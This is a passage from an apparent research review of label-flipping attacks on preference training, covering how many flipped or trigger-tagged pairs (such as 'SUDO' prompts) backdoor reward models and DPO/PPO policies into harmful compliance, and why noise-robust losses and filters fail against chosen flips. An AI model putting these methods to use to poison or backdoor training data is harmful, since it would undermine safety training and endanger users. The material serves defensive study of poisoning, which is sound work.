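The table also gives reason to doubt that reward-model accuracy is a good measure of safety. Under "Random Flip", accuracy fell by only 0.06 points, while the policy's harmful answers nearly doubled. With LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell by half a point and harmful answers rose from 4.71% to 12.11%. On the harmlessness part of Anthropic HH, accuracy rose slightly, yet harmful answers rose from 20.75% to 27.81%. Wang and colleagues observe that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a safer policy. The steady safety scores that Shi and colleagues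 found under random flips are therefore weaker evidence of a safe policy than they seem, and a policy trained on their selectively poisoned reward models could be more or less safe than the scores suggest.

At a flip rate of 1%, RankPoison failed to make answers longer. It needed a rate of at least 3% to have the intended effect.

### Ninety flips for a single answer

A narrower goal takes fewer flips. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tried to raise or lower the score a reward model gives one particular answer relative to all the others. They trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on about 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. To make the task hard, they promoted the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90 pairs, achieved a success rate of almost 100% in both directions and barely changed overall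 accuracy.

They then trained policies on poisoned reward models and checked how often each policy chose a randomly picked target answer. The rate was less than 1% without flips, 93% with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

The flips are again concentrated. The data contain many identical or nearly identical answers, so a small number of flips can cover most of the comparisons in which the target appears, which makes the local flip rate around that answer very high. But a policy that gives one bad answer to one prompt can still refuse everything else, and Wu and colleagues did not measure its safety on other requests. Their language-model results, including the 0.3% figure, also come from a single run. That figure and the 0.5% in SAFER shouldn't both be treated as thresholds for weakening safety in general.

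### What a minimum cost means

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) examines how few flips could steer a reward model to a given target. The analysis starts with a reward model whose features are fixed, so training adjusts only the weights. The labels then affect the final model only through a sum over all answer pairs, where each pair contributes the difference between its two answers' features, multiplied by how often annotators prefer the first answer. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model.

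Suppose three pairs differ in only one feature, by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the first two labels changes the sum by as much as flipping the third alone, so an attack that flipped those two could have flipped just one. This is possible only when the pairs are redundant. If the data had as many independent features as pairs, every set of labels would give a different sum, and every flip would be necessary. In tests on artificial data, attacks could be reduced to fewer flips once there were about five pairs per feature.

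The paper turns this into a lower bound. Write an attack as a list with one entry per pair, showing how much each label changes, and keep only the part v that affects the sum. Then

fewest flips ≥ (sum of the squared entries of v) / (largest entry of v, ignoring its sign)

In the example, the entries of v have sizes 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Their squares add up to 2/3, and dividing that sum by the largest entry gives 1, which is exactly the minimum. There is also an upper bound, which never exceeds the number of flips in the original attack. On the artificial data, the lower bound and a practical estimate of the upper bound differed by a factor of three to four.

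Each bound applies to a particular target. A team can use these bounds to estimate how few flips someone would need to reproduce the effect of a known attack, or which reward functions an untrusted annotator with k labels might reach. The bounds don't give the number of flips at which safety breaks down, because many different reward functions would count as unsafe.

The theory also makes the selector's task easier than it is, because it allows fractional changes, such as turning a label from 100% to 63% in favour of one answer. In practice this would need several annotations per pair. Yang and colleagues' version of the problem for DPO allows only whole flips. The worst-case minimum can be much lower when the features themselves change during training, as they do in real fine-tuning, but Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic to describe practice.

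The experiments on language models started with the 5% of labels that RankPoison flipped and searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. They then trained three models on each set with DPO.

| Data set | Pairs | Reduction in flips | Remaining flip rate | Increase in answer length, before and after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% | 4.3–4.6% | Phi-3.5-mini 44% and 40%; Llama-2-7B 29% and 29%; Llama-2-13B 25% and 37% |
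| Anthropic HH | 160,800 | 20–30% | 3.5–4.0% | Phi-3.5-mini 55% and 27%; Llama-2-7B 108% and 87%; Llama-2-13B 163% and 127% |

Kusaka and colleagues could cut more flips on the larger data set, as the theory predicts, and none on a third one with only 3,820 pairs. But on Anthropic HH, the attack with fewer flips was also weaker. It added only half as much length to Phi-3.5-mini's answers, so part of the reduction in flips came from accepting a weaker effect. They measured answer length, not safety. Even if the same reduction applied to SAFER's flips, it would lower them from 0.5% to about 0.35%, a small change compared with the difference between choosing pairs and flipping them at random.

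### What the selector needs to know

Shi and colleagues could read all 102,000 pairs, change any label, and use a reward model already trained on the clean data. They needed little computing power. Training the autoencoder and extracting its features took about 15 hours on a single high-end consumer graphics card. The hard part for an outsider would be getting the data and the right to change it.

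Knowledge of a trained model also seems to matter for choosing which pairs to flip. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs, then flipped the ones it ranked highest. At a flip rate of 5%, the 1B model's safety score was 91.89, almost the same as without flips, while its chat score fell to 76.82. GPT-4o-mini is a capable judge and could read the answers, but it had no information about how the reward model represents them, and it did not find the pairs that safety depends on. The test used only one judge and one small reward model, and a better judge might succeed.

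Attacks with other goals demand less of the attacker. Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model in RankPoison with a public classifier of harmful answers, and the attack worked about as well. The poisoned policy gave longer answers than the clean policy in 76% of cases, compared with 73% when the attack used the clean reward model, and 8.31% of its answers were harmful. They still assumed access to the whole data set, which they describe as a limitation. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew only part of the data and found that success declined slowly as that knowledge shrank, but they used simulated robots and video games, not language models.

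Annotators are the most obvious people to suspect. Wu and colleagues point out that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 pairs in one safety data set, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. That is more than the highest rate Shi and colleagues tested, but the four could choose only among their own pairs. If 70 annotators labelled equal shares of SAFER's data, four of them would label about 5,800 pairs, including only about 29 of the 510 most influential. To make 510 flips, they would have to reverse almost 9% of their labels, mostly on pairs less influential than those 510. Safety would probably fall by less than 9 points, though nobody appears to have measured this.

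Having several people label each pair further limits which labels the four can flip. If three annotators drawn at random from the 70 vote on every pair, only 0.7% of the panels would include two or more of the four, giving them a majority on about 750 labels in the whole data set. To reach 510 flips, they would have to reverse two thirds of those labels, which leaves little room to pick the most damaging ones.

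Someone further along the supply chain more plausibly has full access. PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix are public, so anyone can download them, train a reward model and study which pairs matter. An attacker would still have to get an altered copy into another team's training run, for example by publishing it as a cleaned or merged version.

An attacker could also flip labels through the training software. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, imagine a fine-tuning tool that recognizes pairs about a chosen topic in a user's data and flips some of them before training. The tool has access to every pair and controls the whole run, so the attack does not require dishonest annotators. They tested this on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic HH, a quarter of which contained hate speech, and flipped between 25 and 100% of that quarter, or 6 to 25% of all pairs. These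 rates are far above those in SAFER. The accuracy of a small reward model fell from 65.74% to 63.66% at the lowest rate and 59.08% at the highest. They also trained GPT-2 policies with up to 762 million parameters, whose answers tended to score lower with the clean reward model after the attack, but they did not count refusals or harmful answers. The experiment makes this kind of access plausible, but it does not show that a tool could do serious damage by flipping half a percent of pairs.

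## How few flips plant a phrase that switches refusals off?

About 200 flipped pairs can reverse much of a reward model's safety ranking if the prompts in those pairs all contain the same secret word. Making the policy itself unsafe takes more flips, and how many more depends on the training method. Rando and Tramèr reported both results in 2023, and later studies of triggered flips build on their set-up.

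### An annotator who writes the prompts

The attacker in the study is one of the annotators. In Bai and colleagues' procedure, the same worker writes a prompt, reads two answers from a model without safety training, and marks the less harmful one. A dishonest worker could end a harmful prompt with the trigger "SUDO" and mark the more harmful answer as the safer one. The attacker wants the backdoor to work for any harmful request, even on topics the poisoned pairs never covered.

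Rando and Tramèr simulated this worker by poisoning a share of the 42,537 harmlessness pairs in Anthropic HH. They trained LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in the usual three steps of imitation, reward modelling and PPO. They assumed, in the attacker's favour, that nobody checks the labels and that PPO reuses the prompts from the reward-model data, so the policy also trains on prompts that contain the trigger.

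### The reward model reverses almost completely

The table shows how often the reward models ranked the safer answer first on about 2,200 test pairs. In the first four columns of results, the attacker added the trigger to randomly chosen pairs. In the last two, the attacker used only the pairs with the widest gap in harmfulness, or only prompts about one topic, such as murder.

| Flip rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger | 7B, trigger, widest gaps | 7B, trigger, one topic |
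|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% | 26.9% | – |

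The 7B model ranks 73.3% of pairs correctly without the trigger, so it would get 26.7% right if the trigger reversed every ranking. At a flip rate of 10%, it gets 27.2% right with the trigger, which is within sampling error of a full reversal. The 13B model falls a little short of its own full reversal, which would be 23.7%. The scores are further evidence that the model is not just guessing, because as the flip rate rises, the pairs it ranks most confidently without the trigger become the ones it most confidently gets wrong with it.

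At a flip rate of 0.5%, or 212 pairs, the 7B model has gone two thirds of the way from its normal accuracy to a full reversal. At every flip rate above zero, all pairs with "SUDO" in the prompt are flipped, so the theory predicts a full reversal in all of these rows if training runs long enough. Training gets closer to a full reversal in the rows with more triggered pairs because the model has more opportunities to learn what the word means.

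The reward models' accuracy without the trigger stays near its starting value as the number of poisoned pairs grows. A team that tested them on ordinary prompts would see no difference between a model trained on clean data and one trained on data with more than 4,000 poisoned pairs.

Choosing pairs for their harmfulness did not help at the lowest rates. At 0.5%, flipping the pairs with the widest gaps reduced accuracy to 49.1%, while flipping random pairs reduced it to 42.5%. Flips about a single topic were also weaker at 0.5%, but from 1% upwards they worked about as well as flips spread over all topics, so the reward model generalized from one kind of harm to others. Rando and Tramèr also tried six other triggers, from a single dollar sign to a long invented word, and got similar results.

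### PPO takes about ten times as many flips

A poisoned reward model affects users only if PPO training transfers its preferences to a policy. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with the poisoned 7B reward models and gave them 224 test prompts, each with and without the trigger. They then scored the answers with a clean reward model, removing the trigger first so that any difference in score came from the answers.

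The backdoor appeared at a flip rate of 5%, or about 2,100 pairs, in both the 7B and the 13B policy, and was stronger at 10%. In one sample prompt, a user wants to plant a mayor's DNA at a crime scene. With the trigger added, the reply from the 13B policy trained at a 4% flip rate was not to do it, but at 5% the reply was that this "would be a good way to frame him".

PPO resists the attack for at least two reasons. First, the policy has to write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it, and at a flip rate of 0.5% only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. On the other 199, the reward model still rewards safe answers. Second, the reward for harmful answers is weak at that rate. An accuracy of 42.5% means that, on prompts with the trigger, the reward model scores the harmful answer higher only slightly more than half the time.

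Neither reason explains a sharp threshold at 5%. From 4% to 5%, the reward model's accuracy with the trigger falls by only about 2 points, and the number of triggered prompts grows by a quarter. Rando and Tramèr warn that their training process is brittle and depends on many settings, so another team could find the threshold somewhat higher or lower.

Two changes made the attack work at 3%. One was a second pass of PPO over the prompts, although the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. The other was poisoning only prompts about murder, which produced harmful answers about murder but few on other topics. Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference.

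At a flip rate of 10%, the average harmlessness score for answers to normal prompts held up, but in the three sample conversations that allow a comparison, both policies replied to the untriggered prompt with only an ellipsis. Anyone reading the answers would notice this side effect.

### DPO is weaker only against chosen pairs

With DPO, triggered flips act on the policy directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues put triggered flips in some of the same 42,537 pairs and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with DPO. They compared flipping randomly chosen pairs with flipping the pairs that a cleanly trained DPO policy separated most strongly. GPT-4 rated answers to 200 triggered prompts from 1 (declines or redirects the request) to 5 (fully complies). The team also used a clean reward model to measure how much the trigger lowered an answer's score. The table gives both measures for Llama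 2 7B after five passes over the data.

| Flip rate | GPT-4 harm rating, random pairs | GPT-4 harm rating, chosen pairs | Score lost to the trigger, random pairs | Score lost to the trigger, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

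On the GPT-4 ratings, flipping 212 chosen pairs (0.5%) did about as much damage as flipping about 1,700 random ones (4%), with ratings of 3.42 and 3.43. Random flips had no clear effect at 1% or below. The ratings are noisy, though. When random flips increase from 4% to 5%, the GPT-4 rating falls while the other measure rises, so a difference of half a point may mean little.

An average rating of 3.42 also doesn't show how often the backdoor works. The model could have fully complied with 60% of the requests and refused the rest, or nearly all its answers could have been moderately bad. Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report an attack success rate that would show which happened.

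At low flip rates, the effect of chosen pairs also depends on the number of passes. After two passes at 0.5%, Llama 2 7B's harm rating was only 2.09 with chosen pairs, compared with 1.99 with random pairs. The gap became clear after three passes and kept growing. At 4%, two passes with chosen pairs raised the rating to 4.18. A lighter penalty on drift (a lower β) also made the backdoor stronger.

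The other two models show the same advantage for chosen pairs, at slightly different rates. These figures are again the drop in score that the trigger causes after five passes.

| Flip rate | Mistral 7B, random | Mistral 7B, chosen | Gemma 7B, random | Gemma 7B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
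| 5% | 3.57 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 7.23 |

At a flip rate of 4%, Gemma does nearly as badly with random pairs as with chosen ones. The choice of pairs therefore matters most when few are flipped. In all three models, flipping 1% of pairs does more damage than flipping 0.5%.

Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast the 0.5% of pairs they needed to poison for DPO with the 4% or more that PPO requires. But the DPO attack used chosen pairs and up to five passes of training, while the PPO attack used random pairs and one pass. When they compared the methods more fairly, using random pairs, a 10% flip rate and two training passes in total for each, PPO and DPO did about equally badly. DPO seems no weaker than PPO against triggered pairs drawn at random, but it is weaker against an attacker who can choose which pairs to poison.

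Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from such an attacker. But the table of reward models shows that chosen pairs gave no advantage at low flip rates even in the first stage. The number of passes might explain part of this. After two passes of DPO at 0.5%, chosen pairs had little or no advantage with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, though they already had a clear one with Gemma 7B. Training a reward model and a DPO policy on the same chosen pairs for the same number of passes could test this.

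### Without the trigger, the attack needs far more flips

Pathmanathan and colleagues also flipped labels in the data for Mistral 7B without changing any prompts. In that test, flipping a selected 25% of labels had the same effect as flipping a random 50%, which undoes nearly everything that preference training could teach. Even flipping randomly chosen pairs with a trigger was more effective than flipping selected pairs without one.

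Mistral's result seems to conflict with the SAFER experiment, where flipping a selected 0.5% of pairs was enough to weaken a reward model. The two studies used very different thresholds for success. In SAFER, the reward model's safety accuracy fell from 92% to 83%, so it still ranked most pairs correctly. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured how harmful a policy's answers became and looked for damage comparable to pure noise. They also selected pairs by the policy's score gap, which in SAFER worked less well at 0.5% than selecting by safety features.

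With a trigger, the flipped pairs don't have to outweigh thousands of correctly labelled refusals. They only have to teach the model an exception.

### How the effect grows with the flip rate

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested triggered flips on a wider range of models. They used UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, they picked pairs whose answers were about equally good overall but differed sharply in that quality, and labeled the answer that was worse on that quality as the preferred one. They poisoned 5% of the pairs, or 3,098, with the trigger "What do you think?", then trained 22 models with DPO.

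With the trigger, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points on a 100-point scale, but honesty scores fell by less than 12 points in every model. Without the trigger, scores usually stayed within 2 points of a cleanly trained model's. The same number of triggered flips can therefore have a large or small effect, depending on which trait they target.

None of these four qualities is safety, and a less helpful answer may even be a refusal. A smaller test on Anthropic HH comes closer to measuring safety. The trigger lowered the harmlessness score of a Llama-2-7B policy trained with DPO by 23 points, and without the trigger the score stayed within a point of normal. An attack on helpfulness there lowered the helpfulness score by 37 points. The harmlessness score comes from a reward model, and Fu and colleagues did not count how many harmful requests the policy answered.

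They varied the poisoning rate, from 0.01% to 5%, only for an attack that doesn't use flips. In this attack, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the chosen answer to mention a brand or a political topic, and the attacker added the trigger to the prompt. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, the fitted curve was

ln(share of answers that mention Tesla) = 143.37 × poisoning rate − 7.41

with the rate written as a fraction, so that 3% is 0.03. The formula gives 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.12% at a rate of 0.5%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each additional percentage point multiplies the share by about four.

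Fu and colleagues' curve for Tesla shows almost no effect at 0.5% and most of the effect above 3%, which suggests that they are wrong to conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. The fitted formula also can't hold everywhere. For mentions of Trump by the same model, it gives a share of nearly 190% at a rate of 3%, when the measured figure was 86%. The curve doesn't show how triggered flips behave at low rates, because rewriting an answer to include a brand name is a different task from reversing a preference for refusals.

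### Some phrases work much better than others

The choice of phrase changed the results as much as the poisoning rate did. At 3% poisoning, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in about 6% of answers when the trigger was "What do you think?", 7% when it was the common word "please", and about 97% when it was "SUDO". This fits the idea of a local flip rate, because many ordinary prompts contain "please" and those clean pairs teach the model not to treat the word as a trigger, whereas "SUDO" appears only in poisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr probably saw little difference between triggers because all of theirs were unusual strings.

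Phrases similar to the trigger can also set off a backdoor. When Llama-3-8B was trained with "What do you think?" as the trigger, that exact phrase lowered its helpfulness by 48 points. Six rewordings lowered it by 2 to 19 points, with "What are your thoughts?" having the largest effect. Users could therefore set off a backdoor by accident if its trigger is an ordinary phrase.

A trigger can be something the attacker never types, such as the date. Fu and colleagues added a line stating the current year to every prompt, with 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned 3% and 2022 or 2023 in the rest. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in the training data, it was 28 and 32. The model had learned something like "2024 or later" from two example years. Such a trigger would affect every user once the date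 arrived, but to plant it, an attacker would need to control a line in every prompt in the data set.

### Does model size protect against triggers?

Larger models were not clearly safer in any of these studies. Rando and Tramèr's 7B and 13B policies became vulnerable at about the same flip rate. Among the Qwen-2.5 models in *PoisonBench*, the trigger lowered helpfulness by 36 points in the 0.5B model and 53 points in the 14B model. But the larger model also had a higher clean score, and as a share of that score the losses were similar, at 78% for the small model and 82% for the large one. For truthfulness, the share rose from 4% to 26%, so size did seem to make that attack more effective.

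Other model families show different patterns. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the newest models that any of these studies fine-tuned date from 2024. Today's leading models are far more capable, and much of their safety training works differently, so the flip rates in this section may not apply to them.

### Share or count?

A flip rate of 5% is about 2,100 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's data. An attack on a larger data set might need the same number of poisoned pairs or the same share. If the number matters, an attacker would still need about 2,100 pairs in a set of one million, or 0.2%, so larger data sets make attacks easier. If the share matters, the attacker would need 50,000, and larger data sets offer protection.

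Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of flipped labels matters more than their number. Their evidence is that two passes of PPO at a flip rate of 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the policy saw more triggered prompts (about 2,550, counting repeats, compared with about 2,130). But the two runs also used different reward models. With the trigger present, the one trained at 3% still ranked 38% of pairs correctly, compared with 28% for the one trained at 5%, so it rewarded harmful answers less strongly. The data set was the same size in both runs, so the share and number of flips rose together and the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

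Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did vary the amount of clean data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, and they reached the opposite conclusion. Their best-known result concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. They found that 250 poisoned documents could make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

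Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of examples: ordinary instructions with good answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and had harmful answers. They varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and tested the model on new harmful requests, with GPT-4o deciding whether it complied. The number of poisoned examples determined the attack success rate almost entirely. They summarized the results in a formula, where n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones:

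attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

The table shows what the formula implies.

| Total examples | Poisoned examples for 50% success | As a share | Poisoned examples for 80% success | As a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 1.7% | 30 | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 34 | 0.03% |

With 100 times as much data, the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results, but the pattern doesn't depend on this formula. They found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, though it needed more poisoned examples. Between 50 and 90 were enough to make it switch from English to German with 80% success at all three dataset sizes.

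### Why the count may not carry over to preference pairs

These examples are supervised fine-tuning data, not preference pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a single answer to each prompt, so a poisoned example directly shows the harmful answer the attacker wants. A flipped pair only marks one existing answer as better than another. *PoisonBench* directly compares the two stages for the attack that inserts brand names and political topics. Poisoning the supervised data achieved an average success of 95% with Llama-3-8B and 86% with Phi-2, a small model. Poisoning preference pairs achieved 43% and 4%. An attack on preference data would therefore probably need more than 34 examples.

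A bigger obstacle is that the fine-tuning experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as refusal data grows. Souly and colleagues always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals without the trigger. When they increased the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, they added only ordinary instructions, which teach the model nothing about refusing. A safety team that enlarges its preference data adds more pairs in which the refusal wins. Those pairs don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict it directly, but they strengthen the general habit of refusing that the trigger has to overcome.

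The two studies also got different results from imitation training. Rando and Tramèr trained a 7B model by imitation alone with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and got no backdoor that worked on new prompts. They therefore credit PPO with spreading the backdoor to new topics. Souly and colleagues got a backdoor that worked on new prompts from a few dozen poisoned examples. Their model was already instruction-tuned and could follow requests in detail, and a grader had confirmed that the answers in their poisoned examples were harmful. Rando and Tramèr started from a base model and used whichever answer crowdworkers had rejected, which was often only slightly worse. The quality of the poisoned examples could matter as much as their number.

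The learning rate and the order of the data also matter. With GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came first, later training on clean data weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack success rate was close to zero. Clean data mixed evenly with the poisoned examples made almost no difference.

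In preference training, whether the number or the share of triggered pairs matters more may depend on how long training runs. One full pass over the data shows the model every triggered pair, however large the data set is, so the number should matter most. If training instead runs for a fixed number of steps on a sample of the data, the model sees fewer triggered pairs as clean data is added, so the share matters. PPO can work this way, because the policy needs only prompts and its training can stop at any point. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues all kept the size of the data set fixed when they varied the share of poisoned pairs, so the number changed too and their results fit either explanation.

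A team with a large data set shouldn't assume that a small percentage of triggered pairs is harmless until someone has varied the number of clean safety pairs while holding the number of triggered pairs constant. Two hundred triggered pairs are 0.5% of Rando and Tramèr's data but only 0.02% of a set of one million.

### Who could plant a trigger?

All of these attacks require control over prompts as well as labels. Someone who only compares answers to other people's prompts can flip labels but can't add a secret word, which is why Pathmanathan and colleagues consider triggered attacks less practical. The annotators in Bai and colleagues' procedure did have this control, because each worker both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that a team could give the two jobs to different people.

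If 70 annotators had each written and labelled an equal share of the 42,537 pairs, each would have handled about 608. One of them could have poisoned the 212 pairs that were enough to make a reward model prefer harmful answers after the trigger. Reaching the 5% that PPO required would have taken four annotators, who would have had to poison almost nine tenths of their pairs. Someone would probably have noticed so many prompts ending in the same strange word.

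A company that trains on feedback from its chat service gives the public similar control, because users write their own prompts and rate the answers, and one person can open many accounts. Rando and Tramèr mention this kind of attack but did not test it. Their attacker judges answers from a model without safety training, whereas a user of a well-trained chat model may rarely receive a harmful answer to reward.

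The most efficient attack on DPO, which used 212 selected pairs, requires an attacker who can edit prompts and labels anywhere in the data and has already trained a policy on a clean copy. A lone annotator or user could not carry it out. The best pairs to flip also depend on the model. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common, but those for Llama 2 7B shared almost nothing with either. An attacker who guessed the wrong model might select pairs that work no better than random ones, which required a flip rate of about 4 to 5%.

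## Do noise-robust training and data filtering stop targeted flips?

A training loss that corrects for random flips can make the damage from targeted flips worse. In the most direct test so far, a corrected form of DPO removed three quarters of the damage from random flips. When an attacker chose the flips, the same loss left the policy almost four times as far from one trained on clean data as ordinary DPO did. Filters that search the data for suspicious pairs have a different weakness, which is that flipped pairs no longer stand out to a model that has already learned them.

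### Two corrections for a known flip rate

At an assumed flip rate ε, the cautious loss cDPO, described earlier, gives the loss for the recorded label a weight of 1 − ε and the loss for the reversed label a weight of ε, which is a form of label smoothing. The bias-corrected loss rDPO subtracts the second part instead of adding it and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss for recorded label) − ε × (loss for reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

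When the policy favours the refusal in the burglary pair by a gap of 2, the ordinary DPO loss is 0.127 for the correct label and 2.127 for the flipped one. At an assumed flip rate of 20%, cDPO gives the correctly labelled pair a loss of 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127, or 0.53. rDPO gives it −0.54, and gives the flipped version 2.79. If one in five such labels really is flipped, the average rDPO loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or 0.127, the same as the ordinary DPO loss on clean data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the two match at any gap. The flip rate has to be the same for every pair, and they suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

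cDPO and rDPO also push the policy differently. If the label is correct, ordinary DPO pushes towards the refusal with a strength of 0.12 at this gap, while cDPO pushes away from it with a strength of 0.08, because the gap is already above ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, where a single pair settles under cDPO. rDPO pushes towards the refusal with a strength of 0.45 if the label is correct, and towards the burglary advice with a strength of 1.21 if it is flipped. rDPO therefore strengthens the push from every label and relies on four correct labels to outweigh each flipped one.

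### Why one rate cannot repair a reversed region

cDPO multiplies an answer's lead over an even split by (1 − 2ε), and rDPO divides it by the same number. That number is positive for any ε below one half, so neither correction reverses a lead for the wrong answer. The table shows where the score gap would settle with ε set to 20% if annotators prefer the refusal 90% of the time.

| Pairs | Labels favouring the refusal | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
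|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | rises without limit |
| 20% random flips | 74% | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| Every label reversed | 10% | −2.20 | −1.05 | falls without limit |

rDPO restores the clean gap exactly in the second row, the case it was designed for. In the last row, the corrected share of labels favouring the refusal is (0.10 − 0.20)/0.6, or −17%. No gap can produce a negative share, so rDPO keeps pushing towards the burglary advice until training ends. cDPO halves the wrong preference, but it does the same to the right one in the first row.

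Assuming a flip rate of 100% would correct the last row but reverse the preference everywhere else. A team is unlikely to assume even 20%. Rando and Tramèr's 212 triggered pairs made up 0.5% of their data, and if a team knew this rate and entered it into rDPO, each lead would grow by only 1%, which is practically the same as ordinary DPO.

### Methods that weight each pair separately

Other methods look for suspicious pairs during training, by comparing each label with the model's current prediction. Dr. DPO, introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, gives each pair a weight proportional to

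e^(−DPO loss / β′)

At the default setting, β′ = 1, this weight is proportional to the probability that the policy currently gives to the recorded label. That probability is 0.88 for the correctly labelled burglary pair and 0.12 for the flipped one. Ordinary DPO pushes about seven times as hard on the flipped pair, so the weights make the two pushes equal. A smaller β′ reduces the weight of high-loss pairs further. Two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of about 1.4 and 0.6 at the default, but 2 and nearly 0 at β′ = 0.1. With 40% random flips, Dr. DPO won 61.65% of its comparisons, while DPO won 49.00%.

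*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents R3M, which adds a separate correction to each pair's score gap and penalizes the total size of the corrections. With the best corrections, no pair can push harder than the penalty weight λ. If λ is 0.3, the flipped burglary pair pushes with a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.88, and the correctly labeled one still pushes with 0.12.

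Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true rewards even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip, as long as the flipped labels are a vanishing share of the data. But the theorem bounds the squared error averaged over the training pairs. If 0.5% of the pairs contain a trigger and their reward gap moves from 2.20 to −2.20, the average rises by only about 0.1. The bound easily allows this, so the guarantee does not rule out a working backdoor.

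R3M was also tested against selected flips, though only on simulated robots. This "irrational" noise flips the labels on the pairs with the largest true difference in reward. At the highest setting, about a quarter of the pairs, robots trained with the standard loss earned 8 to 21% of the return they would have earned if trained on the true reward. With R3M they earned 16 to 26%, so all three robots still performed very poorly.

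The third method, RE-PO, estimates how likely each label is to be correct. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine p, the policy's probability for the recorded label, with η, the reliability of the annotator who gave it:

confidence = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

With η at 0.9, the flipped burglary pair gets a confidence of 0.55 at a gap of 2. Training then gives the recorded label a weight of 0.55 and the reversed label a weight of 0.45, which cuts the push towards the burglary advice from 0.88 to 0.43. At a gap of 4, the push is 0.12, compared with 0.98 for DPO. After each batch, the method moves its estimate of an annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in their labels.

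Tracking annotators helps most against someone who reverses every label, because their estimated reliability falls towards zero and their labels become evidence for the opposite answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) likewise argues for learning a trust value per annotator, because filtering out unreliable sources fails against people who reverse labels systematically. But an attacker who plants a trigger can label honestly most of the time. If four of 70 annotators share the 212 triggered flips, each flips 53 of about 608 labels and is still 91% reliable, slightly above the 90% at which Cao and colleagues start every annotator.

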